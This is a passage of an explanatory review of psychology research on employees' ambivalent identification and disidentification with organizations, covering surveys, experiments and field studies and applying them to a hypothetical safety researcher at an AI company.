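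This looks more like people turning away from the company than becoming torn. But only 19 employees at the older site answered twice, and the study had no comparison group from another company to show what would have happened without the announcement. Mullins and colleagues had also expected the two sites to differ from the start, because staff at the older one were older and had been there longer, but the differences were not statistically significant. They did not treat this as evidence against the scales, and it would be hard to do so with such a small sample.

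Fairness has a clearer link with ambivalence. In *Ambivalent identification mediates the relationship between organizational justice and stress* (2023), psychologists at Sapienza University of Rome surveyed 195 doctors, nurses, technicians and administrators in Italian health care. People who thought their organization treated its workers less fairly tended to be more ambivalent (the correlation between perceived fairness and ambivalence was −0.39). Their average ambivalence score was 2.61 out of 5, well above the engineers' 1.54 and 1.96. Ambivalence probably varies a good deal between workplaces, although translation and national differences in how people answer questionnaires could account for some of the gap.

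The Taiwanese survey gives a hint of how ambivalence might develop. Employees who described their supervisors as abusive disidentified more with the organization (a correlation of 0.34) but identified with it about as much as other employees did (−0.05), so an abusive supervisor may add hostility without removing attachment. Employees who felt that their values did not fit the organization's tended both to identify less and to disidentify more. If the same holds for safety researchers, one with a bad manager could become ambivalent, while one who comes to reject the company's values would be more likely to turn against it altogether.

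None of these scales would detect the version of Ruth who likes both her company and the safety community but cannot satisfy both, because she could honestly deny having contradictory feelings about the company. *When identities collide* (2023) introduces a separate measure of a similar conflict, between who people feel they should be in their organization and who they feel they should be in their profession. A survey of safety researchers would need a measure like this, with the safety community added as another possible source of conflict, to distinguish people with two conflicting loyalties from other loyal employees.

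### Answers from a single day

Most of these surveys questioned people only once, so it is hard to tell what causes what. The Sapienza psychologists propose that unfair treatment makes staff ambivalent and that ambivalence then causes stress. Their data fit that order, but exhausted staff might also judge their employer more harshly, and people in a bad mood might give negative answers to every question. Reports of broken promises at an AI company are hard to interpret for the same reason, because researchers who already distrust the leadership may be quicker to see a change of plan as a betrayal.

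To avoid part of this problem, Chang and colleagues planned to ask about causes, identification and consequences in three rounds a month apart, but all eight organizations refused because of the extra administration. They used statistical checks instead, which gave little sign that a wish to look good had distorted the answers or that one general attitude explained them all. These checks are reassuring about the form of the questionnaire, but they cannot show the order in which events happened.

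Surveying the same people again would show whether their ambivalence lasts, but some people drop out. Of the 72 engineers who answered the first questionnaire, 42 answered the second four months later. The engineers who dropped out had initially answered much like those who stayed, but nobody knows how they felt by the time of the second questionnaire.

The surveys in Taiwan and Italy both invited employees through their managers. The questionnaires were anonymous, but employees who dislike their organization might still hesitate to say so in a survey that came through their boss. Safety teams are small, so age, length of service and job title could identify a respondent. A survey run by the company would probably undercount hostile researchers, and it might also undercount ambivalent ones if they worried about seeming disloyal.

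Answers also depend on the form of the question. Besides responding to the six identification statements, the engineers answered two questions about how much their own identity overlapped with the company's, one by choosing among pictures of overlapping circles. The statements and the overlap questions are supposed to measure the same thing, but they correlated at only 0.48, or 0.63 after correction for unreliability. Answers about ambivalence are probably at least as sensitive to the form of the question as answers about identification.

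Some psychologists have tried to measure identification without relying on what people are willing to report. Matschke, Roth and colleagues compare two kinds of task in *Indirect measures of social identities*. They conclude that implicit association tests, which time how quickly people pair words or images, capture whether people class themselves as members of a group, while the match–mismatch paradigm can distinguish identification from disidentification. Such tasks might reveal hostility that employees would hide from a questionnaire, but researchers would still have to repeat them to find out whether the hostility lasted.

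## Studies of people who define themselves against the National Rifle Association

Elsbach and Bhattacharya (2001), in *Defining Who You Are By What You're Not*, asked people in Atlanta about the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights organization. Members of the public have less reason to hide hostility than employees, who may do so when a survey reaches them through their boss. Researchers who study employees, including Chang and colleagues in Taiwan, have since drawn on the study's definition of disidentification and its ideas about the causes. But hardly anyone in the Atlanta survey belonged to the NRA, so it is unclear how well the results apply to people who leave an employer and turn against it.

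### What opponents of the NRA said

The research began with focus groups, in which participants talked about the NRA more than any other organization. Elsbach told HealthDay, in *I've Gotta Be Me by Hating You* (2001), that the three groups included 27 people, 11 men and 16 women, who saw themselves as separate or disconnected from the NRA. Groups chosen this way can show how people describe their disidentification, but not how those people differ from everyone else.

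One participant said the NRA was in "a different dimension" and its thinking was incomprehensible. Another expected it to cause more vigilante justice and accidental killings. Both remarks appear in *Negative Perception of NRA, Controversial Organizations Helps Many Maintain a Positive Identity* (2001), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal. Elsbach told HealthDay that participants pictured "a bunch of rednecks toting guns" and did not know any members.

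From these conversations, Elsbach and Bhattacharya arrived at the same two-part definition that Elsbach gives in the expanded model: feeling separate from an organization and seeing it as a rival or enemy. Both parts are necessary. Most people feel separate from their local chess club without seeing it as an enemy, and an employee can be in a bitter fight with her company while still feeling that it is part of who she is.

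In *That's Why I Don't Like You*, a dissertation on disidentification between work groups, Gardner (2014) points out that a low opinion of an organization isn't enough for disidentification, which is by definition a way of seeing oneself. Many people think badly of the NRA without making their opposition part of their self-image. Similarly, a former employee's harsh review of an AI company's safety record is evidence of a low opinion, but disidentification requires something more, such as describing oneself as the company's opponent.

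### Why people disidentify

Elsbach and Bhattacharya propose two motives. The first is positive distinctiveness, or standing out in a good way. Someone who values peace, for example, can feel better about herself by contrast with an organization she associates with violence. The second is avoiding negative distinctiveness, or standing out in a bad way. According to INFORMS, participants feared that others would think they agreed with the NRA or belonged to it.

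Neither motive fully explains why people don't just ignore an organization they dislike. In *Us Versus Them*, Bhattacharya and Elsbach (2002) argue that indifference can itself threaten a person's identity. Someone who considers gun deaths a moral emergency might find it hard to respect herself if she were indifferent to the NRA. People who believe that AI could be catastrophic might feel the same about being indifferent to a company they consider reckless.

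The research points to several conditions that make disidentification more likely:

- The person thinks the organization's values conflict with their own.
- They worry that its reputation could rub off on them.
- They hold a stereotyped view of it. INFORMS reports that people were more likely to reject the NRA if they thought all its members felt the same way about gun control.
- They have had little contact with its members.

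Dislike of a single practice can spread to the whole organization. When the restaurant chain Denny's faced charges of racial discrimination, many people came to associate the whole chain with discrimination. Bhattacharya and Elsbach explain such changes with Fritz Heider's balance theory, which holds that people want to agree with their friends and disagree with their enemies. Someone who disagrees with an organization she likes can change her mind about either the issue or the organization. Balance theory doesn't predict which she will choose, and that is the interesting question for a safety researcher who disagrees with her employer.

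Elsbach told HealthDay that people who knew more about the NRA might oppose its views without disidentifying, because their understanding of it was more complex. She considered stereotypes the most important predictor of disidentification, but in the interview she reasoned indirectly, inferring that people who disidentified must be relying on a stereotype because they had little experience of the NRA.

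### The mail survey

To test these ideas on a larger group, the researchers mailed questionnaires to 1,000 randomly chosen households, each with a one-dollar incentive. Of the 962 that arrived, 531 came back, a response rate of 55 percent. The researchers dropped 126 people who said they were not at all familiar with the NRA, which left 405. These respondents were 48 years old on average, 59 percent were men, and 70 percent had professional or managerial jobs. Both papers use this survey, so their agreement is not a replication.

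Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Three statements measured identification, such as "The NRA's successes are my successes", and three measured disidentification, such as "The NRA's failures are my successes". Other statements covered whether values, personal experience or the NRA's reputation had affected the respondent's view of it. The last two scales covered talking about the NRA in public and acting for or against it.

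A statistical model that treated these as seven separate things fitted the answers tolerably, with a score of 0.90 on the index used for the Taiwanese data. The fit was significantly worse when the researchers forced any two of them to be perfectly correlated, positively or negatively. Identification and disidentification were therefore not simply opposite ends of one scale.

Bhattacharya and Elsbach sorted people by whether they scored above 3 on either scale. They counted 55 identifiers, 57 disidentifiers and 293 people who were neutral. (Their introduction gives the number of disidentifiers as 50.) The average scores were:

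| | Identifiers | Disidentifiers | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values affected my view | 4.08 | 4.50 | 3.88 |
| Personal experience affected my view | 3.41 | 2.66 | 2.88 |
| Reputation affected my view | 3.04 | 3.30 | 2.77 |
| I have talked about the NRA publicly | 3.56 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| I have acted for or against the NRA | 2.84 | 2.10 | 2.01 |

Nobody scored above 3 on both identification and disidentification, so by this measure the sample contained no ambivalent people. This is weak evidence against ambivalent identification, because the wording made such people almost impossible to find. To score high on both scales, someone would have to feel personally complimented and insulted when another person praised the NRA. Kreiner and Ashforth's statements about embarrassment leave more room for mixed feelings. Most respondents were also outsiders, who could avoid an organization that made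 them uncomfortable.

Disidentifiers were the most likely to cite their values, and identifiers were the most likely to cite personal experience. Both groups cited reputation more than neutral people did. The researchers had expected reputation to matter more to disidentifiers than to identifiers, but the difference was not significant.

These results are weaker than they look. The survey measured what people thought had shaped their opinion, and people are often wrong about that. It did not measure whether their values clashed with the NRA's or how many gun owners they knew. The gap in personal experience between disidentifiers and neutral people was only 0.22 points and was not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the researchers counted it as support for their prediction. Group membership accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in reputation, compared with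 17 percent of the variation in public talk.

Together, the five scales classified 76 percent of respondents correctly. Classifying everyone as neutral would have been correct for almost three-quarters of them.

Like most of the employee surveys, this one collected answers only once, so the lack of contact could be a result of disidentifying. People who dislike the NRA presumably avoid its members. Bhattacharya and Elsbach cite research showing that people choose information and companions that suit the identity they want.

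Experiments give better evidence that defining oneself against a group has effects of its own. Gardner describes work by Zhong and colleagues in which people who were told they belonged to a group defined only as "not group M" then disparaged group M. In another of the team's experiments, during the 2008 contest between Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, Asian and Latino participants were more likely to favour Obama if they had categorized themselves as "non-White" rather than as "Asian" or "Latino". The label "former OpenAI researcher" might have a similar effect, since it defines someone partly by a group they have left, but unlike Zhong's labels it also signals expertise.

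### Talking and acting

According to Bhattacharya and Elsbach, disidentifiers had talked about the NRA in public about as much as identifiers had, and much more than neutral people. On the action scale, however, identifiers scored higher than disidentifiers, who scored almost the same as neutral people.

This seems to contradict the 2001 paper, which concluded that disidentification can lead to action. Part of the difference is that the 2001 paper counted voicing an opinion as action, while the later paper's action scale covered only volunteering, giving money and joining organizations. Some focus group members had mentioned boycotting companies that supported the NRA, which the scale would not have counted either.

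Identifiers may also have had easier ways to act. The NRA had more than 4 million members and an annual budget of $150 million, so its supporters knew where to donate. Opponents had to find a gun control organization they liked, and only 6 of the disidentifiers belonged to one. The identifiers were not especially active either, as their average of 2.84 was below the midpoint of the scale. They still scored higher than the disidentifiers when the researchers excluded NRA members, so membership dues alone did not explain the difference.

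### From outsiders to former employees

Only 21 of the 405 respondents, about 5 percent, were NRA members. Ten of them identified with it and 11 were neutral, so none disidentified. Bhattacharya and Elsbach do not report how many respondents were former members. Some disidentifiers may have quit the NRA, but the published figures do not distinguish them from people who never joined.

This was partly deliberate, because earlier research had mostly studied members and former members, and the researchers wanted to know about the general public. They also point out that people can disidentify without ever having identified.

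The results of the NRA studies apply most directly to AI companies' outside critics. Someone in the safety community who has never worked at OpenAI is in much the same position as someone in Atlanta who has never met an NRA member. Saraeva surveyed 735 British citizens about the Volkswagen emissions scandal and also found strong links between disidentification and how people behaved towards the company. That suggests the concept applies to ordinary businesses as well as campaigning organizations, but those respondents were members of the public too.

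Values should also matter in disidentification among former employees, because there is already some evidence that they matter among current ones. In the Taiwanese survey by Chang and colleagues, poor fit with the organization's values and abusive supervision together accounted for 22 percent of the variation in disidentification. Employees who disidentified more were more likely to expect to quit within a year (a correlation of 0.37). Some people who leave an AI company over its values may therefore have disidentified before they resigned.

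The wish to avoid a bad reputation should also carry over, and it may be stronger in former employees, who have the company on their CVs, than in opponents of the NRA, who can truthfully say they were never members. Gardner gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose employees and clients distanced themselves from it during the Enron scandal. AI companies are not disgraced in that way, and having worked at one still impresses most employers. A former safety researcher would feel this pressure mainly from people in the safety community who disapprove of the company.

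The results on experience and stereotypes are much less likely to carry over. If knowledge of an organization protects people from disidentifying with it, former employees should be among the last to disidentify. But employees learn about an organization's faults in as much detail as its merits, and in Taiwan, those who described their supervisors as abusive disidentified more. The questionnaire would not help to settle this, because nearly every former employee would agree that personal experience had affected their view of the company, whether they admired it or loathed it.

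Suppose Ruth, the researcher, quits her AI company. She has friends who still work there and knows how much they disagree, so she is unlikely to believe that everyone there thinks alike. She might reserve her anger for the executives, which would be closer to split identification. But her knowledge will go out of date. After a few years she may depend on news reports and other former employees, and her picture of the company could become simpler.

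Ruth might also become more willing to believe bad things about the company. Gardner cites a study by Einwiller and Kamins in which people were more likely to believe a damaging rumour about an entity they disidentified with, and more willing to spread it. If that holds for former employees, Ruth's account of what she saw herself deserves more weight than her account of what the company has done since she left.

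Information would probably affect Ruth differently, too. Many focus group members agreed that they would find it hard to disidentify with the NRA if they learned that it funded rape crisis centres or women's shelters. Bhattacharya and Elsbach concluded that organizations could reduce disidentification by publicizing facts about themselves. But the focus group members were only guessing how they would react, and Ruth left her company even though she knew about the good things it did.

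Unlike an outsider, Ruth also has to explain why she joined. She could say that the company changed, that she was naive, or that she had hoped to improve it from within. Each explanation lets her oppose the company now without condemning everything she did there. The NRA studies don't show which explanation people choose, or whether having to choose one makes them more or less hostile.

Some theory does start with people who belong to the group. Becker and Tausch describe Henri Tajfel's idea that members of a high-status group may come to see its position as unjustifiable, and then leave it physically or psychologically. That could describe a researcher who decides that no private company should have so much power over AI. In UC Davis' *Disassociation From Company Identity Can Foster Change*, Elsbach said that members have to pass through a "purgatory or limbo point" before they can exchange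 an organization's old identity for a new one. She was advising managers on how to change an organization, but people who leave one may go through something similar. Research on people who leave roles is more directly relevant.

The result about talking and acting needs new evidence before anyone applies it to former staff. The action scale combined acts for and against the NRA, on the assumption that people had always acted in line with their present feelings. A disillusioned former member would have scored as active because she had once volunteered for the NRA. The same scale would count Ruth's work for her company as action even if she had done nothing against the company since.

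An Atlanta resident who criticizes the NRA at dinner risks very little and reveals nothing new, but a former employee such as Ruth could disclose facts that outsiders don't have, and she might lose friends, future jobs or money by doing so. Former AI staff who have taken public action had knowledge and contacts that most NRA opponents lacked, so the low scores in Atlanta are a poor guide to how many other former staff will act publicly.

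## Experiments on employees with mixed feelings

If ambivalent employees act on their attachment less consistently than others do, identification should predict their conduct less well. A survey can test this prediction but can't show that ambivalence is the cause, because ambivalent employees may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Experimenters address this problem by randomly assigning some participants to have mixed feelings, usually by asking them to imagine having them.

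### Helping beyond the job description

In *Mixed feelings, mixed blessing?*, Schuh, Van Quaquebeke and colleagues (2016) studied organizational citizenship behaviour, which means helpful things employees do that their job does not require. For example, a safety researcher might stay late to help a product team fix a flaw. In an experiment with 199 employees, identification made people more willing to help in this way, but the effect was significantly smaller when they were also ambivalent. A field study of 564 employees from many organizations and industries found the same pattern. The field study did not tell employees how to feel, so the result does not depend entirely on people's imagination.

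Schuh and colleagues also looked at regulatory focus, which describes whether people pursue goals by concentrating on what they could achieve (promotion focus) or on their duties and what could go wrong (prevention focus). The two were related differently to identification and ambivalence, so some ambivalence may come from an employee's temperament rather than the company's actions. Safety work consists largely of looking for what could go wrong, so it might attract people with a prevention focus, though that is a guess.

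### Harming the employer

In *Ambivalent identification as a moderator*, Ciampa, Schuh and colleagues reused the design of the 2016 experiment to study deliberate acts that harm an organization or the people in it. They recruited 240 American employees through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 228 after dropping those who gave incomplete answers or failed an attention check.

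Participants imagined being managers at a fictitious company called Duran Paints. Half of them read that they identified strongly with it, took praise of it as a personal compliment and saw its successes as their own. The other half read that they did none of this. Within each half, some participants then read that they had mixed feelings and were sometimes torn between loving and hating the company, or between pride and embarrassment at belonging to it. The rest read that their feelings were quite clear. The wording closely followed Kreiner and Ashforth's questionnaire.

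Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether they might do ten things. Seven would harm the company, such as arriving late, claiming hours they had not worked or taking materials home. Three would harm colleagues: blaming someone else for their own mistake, ignoring someone, and looking through someone's private post or belongings. The average ratings were:

| | Clear feelings | Mixed feelings |
|---|---|---|
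| **Harm to the company** | | |
| Does not identify | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Identifies | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| **Harm to colleagues** | | |
| Does not identify | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| Identifies | 1.50 | 1.92 |

Identification lowered harm to the company by 1.11 points (about 1.3 standard deviations) among participants with clear feelings, but by only 0.44 points (about half a standard deviation) among those with mixed feelings. Managers who identified but felt torn scored almost exactly halfway on harm between wholehearted managers and those who did not identify and had clear feelings. On these figures alone, an employer should still prefer an employee who identifies with mixed feelings to one who is indifferent.

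The results for harm to colleagues followed the same pattern but were weaker. Ciampa and colleagues measured effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. For harm to the company, the effect was 0.18 for identification and 0.04 for its interaction with ambivalence. For harm to colleagues, the effects were 0.08 and 0.01, and the interaction was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.073). They point out that the scenario described a tie to the company without mentioning the people who worked there. It should therefore have affected conduct towards the company more, according to the identity-matching principle.

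### How the interaction works

An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. The standard equation is:

Y = b0 + b1·I + b2·A + b3·I·A

Here Y is harm to the company, I is identification and A is ambivalence. Collecting the terms that contain I gives:

Y = (b0 + b2·A) + (b1 + b3·A)·I

The slope for identification, or the change in harm for each extra point of identification, is therefore b1 + b3·A. If b3 were zero, identification would make the same difference to everyone.

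In the Duran Paints experiment, I and A can each be coded as 0 or 1, and the coefficients can be calculated from the averages in the table. This ignores the published analysis's small adjustments for age and gender. The average when both are 0 is 2.55, which is b0. Identification alone lowers the average to 1.44, so b1 is −1.11, and mixed feelings alone lower it to 2.44, so b2 is −0.11. If the two effects added up, managers who identified and had mixed feelings would score 2.55 − 1.11 − 0.11 = 1.33. They actually scored 2.00, so b3 is 0.67. The slope for identification is therefore −1.11 when feelings are clear and −1.11 + 0.67 = −0.44 when they are mixed.

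In the same equation, the effect of ambivalence is b2 + b3·I. Ambivalence raised harm by 0.56 points among people who identified with the company and so had an attachment it could weaken. Among people who did not identify with the company, it lowered harm by a negligible 0.11 points.

*Ambivalent identification as a moderator* also reports the survey of 198 employees who answered the German scales. These employees rated their real attachment to their real employers, on scales from 1 to 7, and rated the same ten harmful acts. The published coefficients for harm to the company are b1 = −0.07, b2 = 0.07 and b3 = 0.05. They fit the other published figures if A is the distance from the average ambivalence score, which was 3.24. The standard deviation was 1.51, so the slopes are:

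- One standard deviation below average: −0.07 + 0.05 × (−1.51) = −0.15
- Average: −0.07
- One standard deviation above average: −0.07 + 0.05 × 1.51 = 0.01

The published figure for the last slope is 0.02, and the difference is due to rounding. Only the first of these slopes was significantly different from zero.

Identification scores vary a lot, so a slope of −0.15 implies a sizeable difference in harm. Among employees with little ambivalence, someone one standard deviation above average on identification would score about 0.43 points lower on harm than someone one standard deviation below, which is more than half a standard deviation of the harm scale. Among very ambivalent employees there would be almost no difference. By these estimates, identification stops predicting harm at an ambivalence score of about 4.6, slightly above the middle of the scale, but a sample of 198 is too small to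 locate that point precisely.

The interaction explained an extra 3 percent of the variation in harm, and the whole model explained 9 percent. The model evidently leaves out most of the reasons why people come in late or exaggerate their hours.

In the survey, identification had no significant effect on harm to colleagues, and the model as a whole was not significant either. But the interaction coefficient was 0.06, about the same as for harm to the company, and the three questions about colleagues had a reliability of only 0.56, below the usual minimum of 0.70. These results therefore don't show that ambivalence makes no difference to how people treat their colleagues.

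### Imagined feelings and real ones

Participants in the Duran Paints experiment read a description of their feelings about the company and then said what they would do. They could easily have guessed that a manager who takes the company's successes personally would not steal from it, and that one who half hates it might. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the description changed their answers, but not that ambivalence changes behaviour. Some participants also didn't absorb the description. Of the 114 who read that their feelings were clear, 26 said afterwards that they had mixed feelings.

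Imagining a decision also has no real consequences. In *To defy or not to defy*, by Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, an experimenter made an unethical request of 149 people, who could comply, refuse or report it. With a real person waiting for an answer, 77 percent complied and 14 percent refused. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a study of 150 workers by Dungan, Young and Waytz, in which participants misjudged how much loyalty and concern for others mattered in whistleblowing and expected organizational factors to matter more than they did.

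Shimul Melwani and Naomi Rothman induced mixed feelings in pairs of strangers instead of asking participants to imagine them, as Young (2021) describes in *“Frenemies” both help and harm each other at work*. The strangers exchanged answers by instant message. To create ambivalence, some pairs discussed questions that encouraged liking, such as what they were proud of, and then had to compare and evaluate each other's achievements. In a later task, these ambivalent participants claimed less of a shared reward than participants who had been led to dislike their partners, and they contributed more helpfully to what they believed was their partner's work. But they also gave the experimenter more damaging feedback about their partners than people in the friendly pairs did. When addressing their partners directly, they were less negative than people in the hostile pairs.

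Melwani and Rothman found a similar mixture of help and covert harm among 166 American retail workers, who reported on real relationships with colleagues. Their feelings were about a person, not an organization, so the finding may not apply to feelings about an employer. If it does, ambivalent employees may be both more helpful and more harmful than an average score suggests. The Duran Paints scores cannot show this, because each participant rated only harmful acts, and only once.

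In *Individual Identity and Organizational Identification*, Guadalupe, Kinias and Schloderer (2020) had employees of a large service company reflect on their own values. On average this reduced their attachment to the company, but it increased attachment among those who were already attached and reduced it among those who identified less. The experiment did not measure ambivalence, but it suggests that a safety researcher who is often asked to think about her values could become more or less attached to her company, depending on how attached she was at the start.

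The participants in the two harm studies had ordinary jobs. The German-language sample was about 29 years old on average and had spent under four years with their employers, and the largest groups in the American sample worked in information technology, education and finance. Ciampa and colleagues deliberately left out sabotage and other extreme or illegal acts. AI companies presumably worry more about a divided safety researcher leaking documents than taking long breaks, but neither study measured leaking.

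### Silence and exhaustion

Mixed feelings may also lead people to do less. *Navigating Ambivalence* (Mignonac, Herrbach and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies, using experiments and field data, of mismatches between an organization's prestige and its support for employees. The worst combination was high prestige with low support, where outsiders admire the organization but employees do not feel that it values them. This combination was associated with ambivalent identification, which was in turn associated with cynicism and silence. Cynicism here means believing that the organization's choices are inconsistent and secretly self-interested. Silence means deliberately withholding ideas, information and opinions about how to improve the work.

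Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, works for a company her relatives admire, on a team that can't get the computing power it needs. The simplest form of the theory suggests she would speak up inconsistently. The results on silence suggest she might stop raising problems altogether, which her managers could easily mistake for contentment.

Tiredness could contribute. In *Identity and stress*, Ciampa, Steffens and colleagues (2019) surveyed 228 employees of care homes for the elderly and found that stronger identification was associated with less exhaustion, mainly among staff who were not very ambivalent. They found no such difference for ego depletion, the feeling that one's self-control has run out. This only partly supports the idea that being torn uses up energy, and the exhaustion may have come first, as it may have in the Italian health care survey.

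How people handle their ambivalence may matter as much as how strong it is. Wu, Schuh and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire that distinguishes four coping strategies, and they class two of these, holism and compromise, as proactive. Researchers could use the questionnaire to test whether an employee who accepts both sides of her ambivalence behaves differently from one who tries not to think about it.

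### Harm or loyalty?

Whether ambivalence makes employees more harmful depends on what counts as harm. In *Does a Good Company Reduce the Unhealthy Behavior of Its Members?*, supervisors rated their staff on a harm scale that included telling outsiders "what a lousy place" they worked for. On that scale, a researcher who publicly criticized her company's safety practices could receive a similar score to someone who insulted colleagues or deliberately worked slowly. None of the ten acts in the Duran Paints experiment involved criticizing the company to outsiders, so its results don't show whether ambivalent employees are more likely to raise concerns.

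Other researchers treat some rule-breaking as a form of loyalty. Dahling and Gutworth (2017), in *Loyal rebels?*, studied constructive deviance, in which people break an organization's rules to help it or the people it affects. A waiter who accepts a regular customer's expired gift certificate is being constructively deviant if he does it to keep the customer, but not if he does it for a bigger tip. Among students with jobs, those who identified more strongly with their organization reported more of this behaviour only if they thought its norms fell short of some better standard. Among working adults, the same was true only of those who felt psychological discomfort. *Loyal Deviance* reports experiments in which people who identified strongly with a group were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm them personally.

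Discomfort seems to turn identification into action in these studies, but to weaken its effect in the research on ambivalence. The difference may be due to the source of the discomfort. An ambivalent employee is unsure about belonging to the company, whereas a loyal rebel may be sure that she belongs and equally sure that a particular practice is wrong. If so, the Ruth who believes in the mission and rejects the executives' decisions should dissent more than the Ruth who has mixed feelings about the company itself. An experiment that varied both kinds of discomfort could test this.

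Dissenters and their colleagues may disagree about whether the dissent was disloyal. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) surveyed 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris for president in 2024 and 340 who supported Donald Trump. Trump's supporters saw the dissenters as less loyal and more likely to defect than the dissenters saw themselves. On a scale from −100 to 100, their warmth towards the dissenters was around −52, while the dissenters' warmth towards their own group was around 62. Colleagues at a company are probably less harsh than political groups in an election. Managers may also judge a concern by who raises it. *When identification with your group matters* argues that leaders find a suggestion more constructive when it comes from someone who identifies strongly with the group. This would put a visibly ambivalent researcher at a disadvantage even if her concern was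 sound.

Strong identification carries its own risks. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied unethical acts that employees commit to benefit their employer. In two field studies, identification was more strongly linked to such acts among people who believed in returning favours. Ciampa and colleagues suggest that ambivalence could weaken this link as well, though they did not test it. If they are right, a researcher with mixed feelings might do fewer favours for her company and also be less willing to play down a model's dangers.

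## Field studies of divided members and of people who leave

Field researchers have studied what people do with mixed feelings over months or years, both those who stayed in organizations they objected to and those who left. The surveys and experiments provide little evidence on this.

### Catholics who opposed their leaders and kept the faith

In January 2002, as reports of child sexual abuse by priests spread, a small group of Catholics met after Mass in a parish basement in Wellesley, Massachusetts. Bruce's *Faithful Revolution* follows the organization they started, Voice of the Faithful, which still uses the motto "Keep the Faith, Change the Church." Its members supported victims, supported priests who had not abused anyone, and campaigned to change how the Church was run. They also wanted others to accept them as real Catholics.

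Gutierrez, Howard-Grenville and Scully (2010) developed the concept of split identification in *The faithful rise up*, a qualitative study of these activists. They describe members who first split their identification, keeping the Church's ideals and rejecting its organization, and then try to repair the split by changing the organization. These members also have to respond when someone challenges their claim to belong.

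Several American bishops did make such challenges, barring the group from meeting on church property. People with split identification still care about belonging, so their leaders can hurt them by saying they don't belong. Someone who simply loathed the Church would not have minded a bishop calling her a bad Catholic.

The activists in Voice of the Faithful seem to have been sincere about their faith. Of the 1,300 members who answered a 2005 survey, 93 percent had grown up Catholic and two in three went to Mass at least once a week (Vaznis, 2005). According to National Catholic Reporter's *Surveys show who may be leaving the Catholic church*, members attended Mass and prayed more than other Catholics, and more often called the Church important in their lives. However, the group ran the 2005 survey itself, and Catholics who had given up on the Church were unlikely to join.

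*The dilemmas of social movement identity* (Ewick and Steinberg, 2014) is an ethnographic study of one local affiliate of a social movement. Its members had to criticize the Church without sounding like outsiders. They managed this largely by reworking familiar stories and telling new ones about who they had been and what they were becoming.

Members also disagree about which parts of an institution define it. Voice of the Faithful objected mainly to how bishops ran the Church. Michele Dillon interviewed openly gay and lesbian Catholics, supporters of women's ordination and pro-choice Catholics, who stayed active in the Church while rejecting the Vatican's teaching on sexuality and gender. A bishop could answer that the Church can't be separated from its teaching. Researchers and executives at an AI company could similarly disagree about whether its real purpose is safety.

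People who mentally split an institution in two don't necessarily campaign to change it. *Sober Intoxication* describes members of four Italian religious communities who lived with contradictions without trying to remove them, which helped keep the institution going. Others may leave. Political Theology Network's *Catholicism Re-Visioned* tells of three women who left the Church and saw leaving as true to the values it had taught them. Gutierrez and colleagues studied people who stayed and organized, so their research can't show how many others made the same split and quietly left.

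Researchers have recently begun to study who leaves. In *Leaving the Catholic Church*, Pummerer, Reinhardt and Nielsen surveyed 583 people once and 271 people repeatedly, and found that weakness in particular aspects of identification predicted an intention to leave. But they measured only intentions, and many people who intend to leave a church never do.

### How Amway gained and lost its distributors

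Voice of the Faithful's members had belonged to the Church since childhood, whereas Amway had to create an attachment in people who joined as adults. The company sells household goods through self-employed distributors, who also recruit other distributors. For the ethnographic study *The good, the bad, and the ambivalent*, Pratt (2000) became a distributor and took part in the work.

Pratt found two kinds of practice at Amway. "Sensebreaking" undermines the meaning people give to their present lives. Amway did this through what distributors called dream building, in which they dwelt on the houses, cars or free time they wanted, and therefore on how far they were from having them. "Sensegiving" supplies a new meaning, for example through a mentor who explains setbacks as steps towards success. Distributors identified with Amway when both practices worked, and de-identified, disidentified or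 became ambivalent when either failed.

On this account, the same practices can produce both devotion and hostility. If a distributor comes to see her old job as a trap and then finds that Amway doesn't get her out of it, she has lost one source of meaning without gaining another, and she knows who persuaded her to see the job that way. This explanation of former members' hostility is more specific than disappointment.

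Sensebreaking would work differently for safety researchers who were worried about AI before any company contacted them, because the safety community had already done it and the company offered them a way to act on the worry. A researcher who is disappointed by the company still has her convictions, so she should find it easier than an Amway distributor to leave without a crisis. This is an extrapolation, since Pratt studied only one company and did not try to establish what share of distributors ended up in each state.

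Ambivalence does not have to end in departure. Pratt and Rosa (2003), in *Transforming work-family conflict into commitment in network marketing organizations*, studied three companies whose workers felt torn between the business and their families. The companies treated workers as family and brought their actual families into the work. This reduced the conflict between the demands of work and family, and the workers' ambivalence turned into commitment. An AI company that hires its researchers' friends and invites outside safety researchers to its events might have a similar effect, intentionally or not.

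### Tempered radicals

Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, studied "tempered radicals", people who were committed both to their organization and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. A feminist executive in a company run by men is a typical example. They call this stance ambivalent, but it doesn't require disliking the organization. Many tempered radicals have two conflicting loyalties, like the Ruth who likes both her company and the safety community.

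CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing for managers, presents the stance as an alternative to exit, surrender and assimilation. Meyerson and Scully describe several ways to maintain it. Tempered radicals pursue small wins, limited changes that can succeed without a wider conflict. They learn to speak both the organization's language and the cause's, and they stay in touch with people outside who share their commitment. Meyerson and Scully prefer this to compromise, because compromising can lose what was valuable in both positions.

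Colleagues may find tempered radicals too radical while their friends in the cause find them too tame, and both may call them hypocrites. Each small concession also makes the next one easier, until the person becomes part of the culture they meant to change. Glessmer (2025), in notes on reading the article, describes holding back criticisms and feeling that either speaking up or staying quiet would let someone down. Glessmer found the article irritating at first, but reading it made Glessmer more patient with other people trying to change things from inside. People can evidently use the concept to make sense of their own position, so a researcher who calls herself a tempered radical may be drawing on what she has read as well as her own experience.

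Most tempered radicals promote causes that their employers did not hire them to promote, as a feminist banker does when she promotes feminism at her bank. AI companies, however, hire safety researchers to look for dangers, so a safety researcher who objects to a release may just be doing her job.

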